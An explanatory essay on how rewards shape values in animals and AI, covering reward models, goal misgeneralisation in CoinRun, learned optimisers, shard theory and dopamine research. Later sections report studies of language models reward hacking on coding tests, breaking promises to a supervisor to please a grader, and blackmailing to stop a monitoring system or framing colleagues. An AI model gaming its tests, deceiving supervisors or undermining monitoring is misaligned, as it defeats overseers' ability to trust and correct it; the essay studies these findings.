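An Atari agent's reward comes from changes in the game's score, which DQN's designers reduced to −1, 0 or +1. When a task has no score, designers have to write the reward themselves. In Jensen's grid world, for example, a penalty for each step favors short routes.

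It is much harder to write a formula for a helpful answer. Developers of language models therefore often train a second network, called a *reward model*, on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a common training method assumes that

chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

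If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses A over B is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit people's choices, and the developers then use the score as the reward. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

A reward model sets the reward, while a critic predicts how much reward is still to come. Later rewards correct a critic's errors, but nothing else in the training loop corrects a reward model's, so the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. A more robust critic, such as the one in *DVPO*, may limit the damage, but developers can't use it to find out what the reward should have been.

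For mathematics and code, a program can check the work by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. A typical reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Developers in 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on such checks to train language models to reason. Jiang and colleagues' agents learned from a similar signal in 2025, since a program can check whether a Sokoban puzzle has been solved. These rewards are consistent and easy to produce, but they cover only what the program checks, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning.

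An artificial agent's reward does not normally depend on its needs. A point in an Atari game counts the same whether it is the first or the thousandth, while an animal's third drink is worth much less to it than the first. But researchers can build needs into an agent. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* models how animals feed by combining deep reinforcement learning with a reward based on the agent's internal state.

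### A part that learns and a part that supplies rewards

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, similarly divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, striatum and hippocampus. It starts with almost no knowledge and learns during an animal's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that supply rewards and other training signals. A squirrel and a person could then have similar learning algorithms but pursue different goals because their steering subsystems reward different things.

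The steering subsystem has no access to learned concepts such as "friend" or "debt". It has its own simple senses and receives the learning subsystem's predictions of what is about to happen to the body. In *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, Byrnes uses this to explain the salt result. The rats' learning subsystem predicted salt whenever the lever appeared, and an innate circuit treated that prediction as bad when the body had enough salt and good when it did not.

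Byrnes contrasts this with an experiment in which rats did not adjust to a new need. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, unless they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes suggests that predictions about the body fade quickly when the outcome is a few steps away. The salt had come as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas these rats had to press a lever, walk over and open a flap before they could drink.

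Robinson and Berridge instead emphasise that their rats responded to a cue, while the other rats had to choose an action. One result supports Byrnes's explanation. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing a lever for food once full, but rarely opened the flap to get it. Opening the flap is also an action, but it comes just before the food. The smell of food at the flap could have contributed to this difference, though a later study also found that past experience mattered less for actions closer to the reward.

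Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the division sympathetically. Its author proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes concludes that a brain-like AI would have an explicit reward function and that nobody yet knows how to design a safe one. He treats today's language models as a different kind of system.

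Critics can question where the boundary lies. Curiosity, for example, might come from how the cortex is organised rather than from an innate reward circuit. Byrnes accepts that when a cortical signal affects reward through a brainstem connection, it is somewhat arbitrary which subsystem the connection belongs to. Experience also affects the reward signals themselves. When Bacharach and colleagues switched on AgRP neurons, mice had a modest dopamine response to a chocolate-flavoured food before they had tried it and a much larger one afterwards.

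A second difficulty is that some of dopamine's training signals do not seem to come from innate rewards. Costa and colleagues found dopamine prediction errors about neutral cues in rats before any reward was involved, and Greenstreet and colleagues found errors that depended on an animal's own habits. Byrnes's division allows for training signals other than reward, but these two signals depend on predictions the animal has learned, so the steering subsystem could not produce them alone.

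## Do learners come to value the reward they are trained on?

An agent's reward function does not determine what the agent will pursue after training, even when everyone can read that function. Training compares policies only in the situations that occur, and policies with different aims can earn the same reward in all of them. If a coin is always at the right-hand end of a level during training, an agent that heads for the coin gets the same score as one that heads right.

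The learning rule doesn't separate these aims either. A common rule for training a policy changes each weight after an action:

change in weight = learning rate × δ × s

Here s is how much a small increase in the weight would raise the log probability of the action just taken. Reward affects the weights only through δ, which depends on how good the outcome was but not on which feature of the scene made it good.

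Suppose a simple agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which is always on the right during training. It chooses a direction by adding two weighted signals. One marks the way right and has strength 1. The other marks the way to the coin and has strength 0.2, because the coin is small and hard to detect. Both weights start at 0 and grow in proportion to their signals, so when the first reaches 5, the second has only reached 1. If a tester then puts the coin on the left, the agent goes right, away from the coin, because going right scores 5 × 1 = 5 and going left scores 1 × 0.2 = 0.2.

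In animals, the gap can arise at two points. Evolution favoured animals that left descendants, but the reward circuits that evolved respond to things like sweetness and touch, even when the sweetness comes from saccharin. An animal can then learn to pursue something other than what its reward circuits respond to. In Pan-Vazquez and colleagues' experiment, mice worked for a sound that signalled dopamine stimulation, but not for the stimulation itself.

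### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning agents. An agent with this problem keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that gets lost because its skills fail has a different problem.

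Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, the team put it in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

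An agent that ignores coins will still reach some of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later test in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The first agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues' agent had two outputs, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated value. The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, but the critic gave high estimates at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. When the team made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The agent's policy was to go right, which an observer could not have predicted from either the reward function or the value estimate.

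The same thing happened when the goal had no fixed position. An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another maze, agents earned reward for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, and the agents later went out of their way to collect every key even when there were twice as many keys as chests.

More varied training helps a great deal. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the CoinRun agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them wherever they were. The 2023 work used a different method, in which the agent kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward, and this agent turned back for coins that the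 standard agent missed. These are good fixes for a known ambiguity. But the designers already knew they had to separate the coin from its position, and in a harder task they may not know which features occur together.

### Optimisers inside a trained network

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and others raised the possibility that training could produce a *learned optimiser*, a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. That objective might differ from the reward function used to train the network. If it did, the network would be more worrying than one with bad habits, because it could find new ways to reach the wrong goal.

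A meta-reinforcement learner is a possible model because its slow training produces a second learner inside the network. It is unclear what this inner learner pursues. In one of the 2018 simulations, Wang and Kurth-Nelson altered the error signal going into a network with frozen weights, and the network's choices followed the altered signal. So the inner learner pursued its input, which matches the real reward only while the designers keep the two connected.

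However, the designers provided this input. Nobody in that research showed a network developing its own objective that conflicted with its reward. The coin experiments don't show this either, since a collection of learned responses would produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisers. Goal misgeneralisation can occur without them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) writes that he thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned but that he remains very worried about future ones.

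### Is reward the goal?

Hubinger worries that the objective might be wrong. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner questioned whether reward is normally the objective at all, using the slogan "reward is not the optimization target".

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing that led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later, the robot learns that the button changes its behaviour. Turner sees no reason why it would then try to press the button. No press has strengthened a tendency to seek the button, and a robot that cares about tidying would expect to tidy less if it trained itself to press the button instead.

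Some reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for leaving descendants but did not produce people who mainly want descendants. Others cite theorems showing that certain algorithms always find the policy with the most reward. These theorems assume that the agent tries everything often enough, which no agent does in the real world. For example, people can avoid addiction to a drug by never taking it.

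Turner's argument was about algorithms that train a policy directly. A question on an online forum, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For instance, an agent that plans by searching for actions with the highest predicted reward aims at reward in a fairly literal sense.

Language models pose a more practical difficulty. Unlike the robot, which starts with no thoughts about its button, a language model has already learned from text that automated graders score the answers of models like itself. If it reasons about the grader and this earns reward, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that the original argument did not account for this.

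*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models come to value the reward they are trained on. A model that wants to please its grader usually acts just like one that wants to do what its developers intend, so the team needed a case where the two would act differently. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

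The team applied this to two snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, it also sided with the grader over users or developers more often on average, though the change varied by test. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, its behaviour changed comparatively little over training, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone.

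This is the best evidence against a general version of Turner's claim. Turner has pointed out that a model that cheats on a test is exploiting a badly designed task and need not care about reward itself. That explanation is less convincing here, because changing only the model's beliefs about the grader changed its behavior. But the method can't show whether the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The snapshots also lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

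### From rewards to human values

Turner and Quintin Pope extended the argument to people in shard theory. A *shard* is an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. In an example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a person sees a friend smile, which triggers a reward in the brain. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such rewards, the person has a friendship shard, which favours plans that involve friends. The person comes to value friends, though the reward was only for something like a smile.

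This account explains why people's values vary with context and can conflict. Critics object that many human traits are partly heritable, which seems odd if values grow out of each person's history of rewards. Shard theory can accommodate this, since genes may affect which things are rewarding. A more serious problem is that no one has defined a shard precisely enough to find one in a brain or count those in a network, so a supporter can explain almost any choice afterwards by naming a shard that favoured it.

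Byrnes gives a more central role to the value estimates that the brain learns from its innate rewards. When a person considers a plan, the brain estimates how good it will turn out to be, and a plan with a high estimate feels appealing. On this view, the estimate also determines which plan the person chooses. Someone who has learned to predict reward from a friend's company will want that company, without needing to think about reward.

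The CoinRun agent illustrates a possible problem with this view. Its value estimates favoured the wall, but its policy took it past the wall every time. If the brain also trains action selection separately from value estimates, people's value estimates may not predict what they will pursue. Byrnes could reply that the agent had no plans to evaluate. Its critic helped to train the actor but was not used to choose actions during play, whereas in Byrnes's model the value estimate affects each decision as it is made. How far the CoinRun result applies to people then depends on how often brains choose that way.

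### The same reward can teach different lessons

Researchers can vary how a language model is trained and then observe what it does. Much of this work concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model gets its reward without doing the intended task. In late 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and others in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. The models began to misbehave in other ways too, including sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals.

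In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found the same effect with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. Models that learned these tricks became more willing to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes did not.

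Anthropic's study had found that changing the wording of the training prompt could largely prevent this, and Jose and Stastny confirmed it. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but in other situations they behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. The reward function was the same with or without this permission. This fits the view that reward strengthens whatever led to it, since cheating with permission and cheating against instructions involve different reasoning. The remedy may not work for all models, because another team found no measurable benefit in the ones it tested.

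Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same permission in advance, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. Its training runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a measure of misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A model's stated views are therefore a poor guide to how later rewards will change its behaviour.

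Examples of good behaviour can have the same weakness as rewards. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 made-up dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time. Training it on roughly 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the transcripts also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

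The team matched that 1% with about 1/28 of the larger amount of text by training the model to advise users facing their own ethical dilemmas. This model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score without improving separate audits, much as the CoinRun agent solved its training levels by going right without learning to look for coins. Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate text, so they are evidence about how trained values generalise, and only indirectly about reward. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

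Earlier training also affects which values a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended character, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. Jose and Stastny suggest why documents worked there but failed to make cheating harmless. In their own tests, documents could create a new association, such as one between reward hacking and a particular ethical stance, but struggled to override the existing one between cheating and bad character.

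Despite these successes, alignment training is still not dependable. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Researchers will therefore have to look inside models to learn what drives them.

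### "Value neurons" in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found something in a language model that resembles the brain's reward signals. They used temporal-difference learning to train a small network to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether the model would answer a problem correctly. They then discarded the inputs that mattered least, and found that fewer than 1% of the units in a layer were enough to predict this about as well as the full layer. They call these units value neurons.

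They also looked for units that track prediction errors. After each paragraph of an answer, they had the model finish the problem many times and counted how often it succeeded. If a paragraph raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9, the prediction error is 0.5 with γ = 1. Activity in some units rose when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake, and the team called these units dopamine neurons.

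Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one early layer at a time cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 75% to 20%, averaged across four layers. Removing random units had almost no effect. In the one layer where the team compared reasoning with factual recall, the damage was largely confined to reasoning, and the model remembered facts about as well as before. The units may not be specific to value, however, because removing units chosen by a general measure of importance also lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points in one layer. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and warn that some value neurons may simply be units with unusually large activity.

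The names also overstate what the units do. Dopamine trains the brain, but nothing in this study suggests that the "dopamine neurons" train the language model. The value neurons carry a forecast of the model's success, which it could make without valuing success. A more direct test would be to artificially raise the value neurons' activity while the model considers one of two equally good options. If the model then chose that option more often, these neurons would at least be helping to determine what it pursues.

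### What the brain findings favour

Dopamine recordings alone can't show which of these positions is right, because all of them require a signal that trains the learner. A reward prediction error could teach an animal to care about juice, the light that precedes it or the feeling of being rewarded. The experiment in which mice worked for a sound supports Turner's view over the idea that animals simply pursue the training signal, though drug addiction suggests that people can come to pursue something close to that signal.

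Experiments that change behaviour give Byrnes some support. D1 cells in the striatum encourage actions and D2 cells suppress them, as we would expect if their predictions help decide what an animal does. The salt experiment gives stronger support, because no reward had ever strengthened the rats' approach to the salt lever. Byrnes's innate circuits can explain why the rats approached it, but a simple version of shard theory can't. Value estimates can't account for everything, though, since Greenstreet and colleagues found a dopamine signal that strengthens habits regardless of reward.

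The prefrontal findings bear most directly on learned optimisers. Blocking plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex did not stop Hattori and colleagues' trained mice from learning from reward, but silencing the region largely did. Slow changes in a brain therefore seem able to build a fast learner, as Hubinger's idea requires. The experiment did not show that the fast learner has an objective of its own, because the mice sought water throughout. If prediction trains the cortex, as Blanco-Pozo and colleagues propose, the cortex may supply knowledge of the situation while other regions supply the goal.

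A variation on the coin experiment could test this in mice. Experimenters could train them with a click that always accompanies water, then block plasticity in both the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum and let one spout click without giving water. If the fast learner pursues water, the mice should soon abandon that spout. If they kept returning for the click, the fast learner would have picked up a goal that its reward never specified.

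## Does shared learning machinery imply shared values?

If people acquire most of their values by learning from reward, and artificial agents learn by a similar rule, then agents with similar experience might end up with similar values. The essay *Shard theory* raises this possibility because developers often train AI by reinforcement learning, so an account of how rewards build human values might also apply to AI. The evidence about representations strengthens the argument, because a brain and a machine would share both the learning rule and the features it attaches value to, such as the other cars in a racing game.

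The argument leaves out the reward function. The equation for δ works with any r, and so do the distributional and meta-learning versions. Brain anatomy suggests that this is a significant gap, because a few simple rewards are not enough to produce an animal's whole range of goals. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases that sort the mouse brain's neurons into thousands of types. The cortex, striatum and other learning regions largely repeat the same types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain far more distinct ones. Using the same division as Byrnes, Chen and Macosko propose that evolution enlarges the learning regions by copying, but builds the reward function from many specialised parts. If so, a machine could share an animal's entire learning system and still lack most of what sets the animal's goals. The reward function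 is somewhat less complex than the number of cell types suggests, though, because many cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem run reflexes such as swallowing.

Cats are an example of a small change in what an animal finds rewarding. Unlike most mammals, they do not prefer sugar. Li, Li and colleagues (2005) traced this to a broken gene for half of the sweet receptor in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*. According to the review *Cats and Carbohydrates*, a nerve that carries taste signals in cats responds to salt, sour and bitter tastes but not to sugars, and lions have the same broken gene. A cat doesn't need a different learning rule to ignore sugar. However, the broken gene stops cats from tasting sweetness at all, so they don't show what happens when two animals taste the same thing and only one finds it rewarding.

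### The same rule with opposite rewards

Two imaginary learners use the same distributional rule but receive different rewards. Each has predictors at τ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which settle at the corresponding expectiles of its rewards. Learner A receives a reward of 0 after the first cue, always 4 after the second, and either 2 or 6 with equal chance after the third. Learner B receives the same amounts with the sign reversed.

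| Cue | A's reward | A's predictions | B's reward | B's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Second | 4 | 4, 4, 4 | −4 | −4, −4, −4 |
| Third | 2 or 6 | 3, 4, 5 | −2 or −6 | −5, −4, −3 |

In A's dissimilarity matrix, the distance between the first and second cues is √(4² + 4² + 4²) = √48, or about 6.9. The distance between the first and third cues is √50, and between the second and third it is √2. B's distances are the same. A researcher who compared only the matrices would find a perfect match, even though A seeks the second and third cues and B avoids them.

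B's predictions are A's with the signs flipped and the order of the predictors reversed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) explains that this way of comparing representations is unaffected by all such changes. An encoding model would not detect the difference either, because a regression can use negative weights to predict B's activity perfectly from A's.

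Another test, called stitching, feeds one network's representation into another's output stage through a small trained adapter. If the adapter can flip signs, B's output stage will make the same choices from A's predictions as it does from B's. This result would correctly show that A and B carry the same information about the cues, but researchers would have to leave out the adapter to expose the difference in sign. B's output stage would then receive A's predictions unchanged and start to seek the cues that B avoids.

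The simplest measurement is to let A and B choose between the first and second cues. A takes the second, and B takes the first. Recording whether activity rises or falls after the second cue is less reliable because some cells, such as D2 cells in the striatum, fire less when they predict more reward. An experimenter who recorded activity would also need to activate the cells and see whether the animal then does more or less of what it was doing.

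Different matrices don't prove that the values differ, either. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) shows that a matrix can change while the network's function stays the same. For example, if A's third predictor fired twice as strongly and the next stage halved its weight, all the distances would change, but A would make the same choices.

### Inferring reward from behaviour

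The choice test separates A from B only because we know that both learners try to get more reward. An observer who sees only behaviour has to work out the reward function from it, a problem known as inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a given behaviour is usually optimal under many different reward functions. A reward of 0 for everything is an extreme case, since it makes all behaviour equally good.

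More varied observations can rule out many of these candidate reward functions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an experimenter who can freely change where actions lead needs only a few experiments to recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible. Moving the coin in CoinRun is one such experiment, because it separates a reward for coins from a reward for going right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can reveal the reward function up to a constant. Their proof applies to learners whose choices are random in a particular way that favours better actions.

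People don't follow such a simple rule, and they make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore treats behaviour as the joint result of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into choices. Suppose an observer sees A choose the second cue. A planner that maximises A's rewards would make this choice, but so would one that minimises B's rewards, or one that always chooses the second cue whatever the rewards. Watching A in more environments doesn't help, because the first two explanations always predict the same behaviour.

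Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reveal their values either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a planner paired with the opposite of the person's reward function is about as simple as the true pair. Some explanations that reveal nothing about values, such as a planner that ignores rewards, are simpler than any realistic account of a person's goals and biases. Without further assumptions, whatever a helper does, some reward function fits everything it has seen and makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

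In practice, nobody concludes that a friend who keeps ordering coffee hates coffee. People largely agree about when others are being irrational, which suggests they share assumptions about how goals lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone.

Knowledge of the brain's learning machinery could supply some of the assumptions needed to infer an animal's reward function from its behaviour. For example, if a positive prediction error strengthens the preceding action, the brain is not a planner that minimises reward, at least when reward means the signal a learner is built to increase. Shared machinery would then make the animal's reward function easier to infer, even if that function were nothing like the machine's. Zhu (2026) makes a related argument about people in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*. Brain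 recordings can distinguish between two models that predict the same choices if the models predict different brain signals.

Zhu adds that no data of any kind can determine which of a person's desires should count as their real interest. In one model of addiction, the value that drives a choice is a mixture of long-run and short-run value:

value = λ × long-run value + (1 − λ) × short-run value

Suppose a cigarette is worth −5 to a smoker in the long run and 5 in the short run, and λ is the weight on the long-run value. With λ at 0.8, the weighted average is −3 and the smoker declines. If the sight of a lighter lowers λ to 0.3, the average rises to 2 and the smoker accepts. A brain scan might detect the change in λ, but calling the cigarette a mistake requires a judgement that the long-run value matters more.

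Language models present the same difficulty. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that two reward functions can lead to identical outputs in training and very different behaviour later. It suggests estimating a range of plausible reward functions instead of just one.

### What the machinery does shape

Learners A and B seek different cues, but they have the same attitude to risk if they act on their most pessimistic predictor. For A, that predictor values the certain outcome at 4 and the gamble at 3. For B, it values the certain outcome at −4 and the gamble at −5, so both learners choose the certain outcome. Machinery can therefore affect the form of a learner's preferences, such as its attitude to risk, without determining which things it prefers.

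Impatience can work in the same way. If half of a learner's cells have γ = 0.9 per second and half have γ = 0.5, and the learner averages their estimates, its preferences will change as rewards get closer. Suppose it can have a reward of 1 after one second or 1.6 after four. The sooner reward is worth 0.70 and the later one 0.57, so it takes the sooner one. If both are ten seconds further away, they are worth 0.16 and 0.18, so it prefers to wait. A learner that plans to wait will therefore give in to temptation when the sooner reward is close. If the rewards are replaced with penalties of the same size, the same discount factors make a learner procrastinate. It plans to take the small penalty early, but when the time comes it puts it off and takes the larger one.

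In any learner that uses prediction errors, the effect of a reward also depends on what the learner expected. In people, expectations may affect mood too. *Tonic dopamine and biases in value learning* (Romero Pinto and Uchida, 2023) cites studies in which mood depended more on recent prediction errors than on how good the outcomes were. If a dopamine system's responses also adapt to the range of rewards on offer, as the efficient-coding model proposes, the same extra drop of juice will have a larger effect when rewards vary little.

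Learners that share machinery may also fail in the same ways. Normally, a prediction error shrinks as the value estimate approaches the reward. Suppose a drug forces an error of at least 1 with every dose, however high the estimate is. With a learning rate of 0.1, each dose adds at least 0.1 to the estimate, so after about 40 doses the drug's estimated value passes that of a natural reward worth 4, and it keeps rising. This failure depends only on the learning rule, so an artificial agent with the same rule would be just as vulnerable if something could force its error signal, whatever its reward function. Real addiction is more complicated than this example.

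A different failure occurs when a reward function no longer suits the environment. Chen and Macosko argue that processed sugar and social media exploit innate drives for high-calorie food and social approval, which evolved under different conditions. They compare this to AI, where an agent can learn to exploit a badly chosen reward.

These similarities apply only to agents that share the relevant brain mechanisms. A standard DQN has one discount factor and chooses by average value, so it neither reverses its preference between delayed rewards as they get closer nor avoids risk. Learning from prediction errors does not by itself make an agent impatient or cautious in the way humans are.

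### One mechanism, different outlooks

*Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* suggests how two people could share a learning rule and a reward function but have different outlooks. Long-lasting mild stress in rodents, a common model of depression, silences many dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area. Many studies of depressed people have found weaker learning from good outcomes, while learning from bad ones is less affected or even stronger. If every cell carried the same error, silencing some of them should instead weaken learning from good and bad surprises alike.

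The proposal resolves this by assuming that the silenced cells are mainly the optimistic ones. With the same three predictors as before, losing the one at τ = 0.75 lowers the average prediction, but only when the outcome is uncertain:

| Outcome | Average of all three predictors | Average without the optimistic one |
|---|---|---|
| Win or lose $1, equal chance | $0.00 | −$0.25 |
| $1 or nothing, equal chance | $0.50 | $0.375 |
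| A certain $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

An agent with the full set of predictors is indifferent between a certain 50 cents and the gamble on $1 or nothing, while an agent with the reduced set takes the certain money. In the paper's simulations, which used many more predictors, the model without optimistic cells was also more averse to risk, predicted lower rewards and learned faster from losses than from gains. The reward for winning a dollar was the same in both models. This fits research on depression, which has surprisingly found little evidence that it weakens the immediate pleasure of a reward.

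The most speculative step is the assumption that depression silences optimistic cells in particular. Not every animal model shows the loss of active cells, and risk aversion and unequal learning do not appear in every study of depressed people. The theory also doesn't directly explain why depressed people tend to make pessimistic predictions about specific future events. It does make the testable prediction that suppressing D1 cells in the striatum for a long time, but not D2 cells, should produce symptoms like those of depression.

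Romero Pinto and Uchida propose a different cause, the background level of dopamine. D2 receptors bind dopamine much more tightly than D1 receptors, so at normal levels most D2 receptors are occupied and most D1 receptors are free. On a simple binding curve, raising the background level from 50 to 100 nanomolar makes D2 receptors about 70% less sensitive to a small change in dopamine, but D1 receptors only about 9% less sensitive. Since D2 cells learn mostly from bad surprises, raising the level makes the learner more optimistic, and lowering it makes the learner more pessimistic. Romero Pinto and Uchida connect pessimistic predictions with depression, and optimistic ones with gambling, addiction and mania.

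Recordings could help distinguish these explanations. A shortage of optimistic dopamine cells would favour the first. If the background level is responsible, the full range of cells could still be active, with the bias arising in the striatum. Under either explanation, two brains with the same reward function and the same basic circuit could make different choices.

### Similar experience and social rewards

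Defenders of the inference could reply that people and AI systems increasingly learn from the same material. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an openly speculative essay, argues that human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language and only partly connect to basic rewards. If so, a language model that learns from human writing would already have much of what it needs to share those values. But a model could have the concept of fairness without caring about fairness, just as a person can explain what fairness requires and still cheat.

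Humanlike concepts can nevertheless make values easier to teach. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths show in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* that agents whose representations resemble people's can learn an individual's values with less harm along the way. This is the best case that shared representations matter, because it connects them to learning values and not just to predicting brain activity. But the agents still need a signal of what people value. The example of Learner B suggests that the same concepts could make it just as easy to learn the opposite values from a reversed signal.

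Some animals have reward functions that make them learn from those around them. Asterisk's essay describes how a young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine cells signal whether each note came closer to the remembered song than expected. The bird's genes don't need to specify the song, only a reward for matching the tutor. Because this reward depends on the tutor's song, birds born with the same reward function can learn similar songs from a shared tutor or different songs from different tutors.

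People may have many rewards of this kind. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict innate reactions from a person's current thoughts. A baby laughs when tickled because the touch is slightly alarming but safe. As the child grows, the circuit that predicts laughter starts responding to more abstract combinations of threat and safety, such as a joke. In this way, an innate reaction can become attached to ideas that evolution could not have specified in advance. The details are far from confirmed. If the theory is right, a machine with all of a person's experiences but none of these innate reactions would learn what people laugh at but have no reason to find it funny.

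Developers already give language models a kind of social reward by training them on human judgements, which brings the models' behaviour closer to what people approve of. But a learner can come to care about approval itself rather than the people who give it. The o3 experiment is a warning of this risk. Whether the model kept its promise came to depend heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, although its training focused on capabilities rather than social behaviour.
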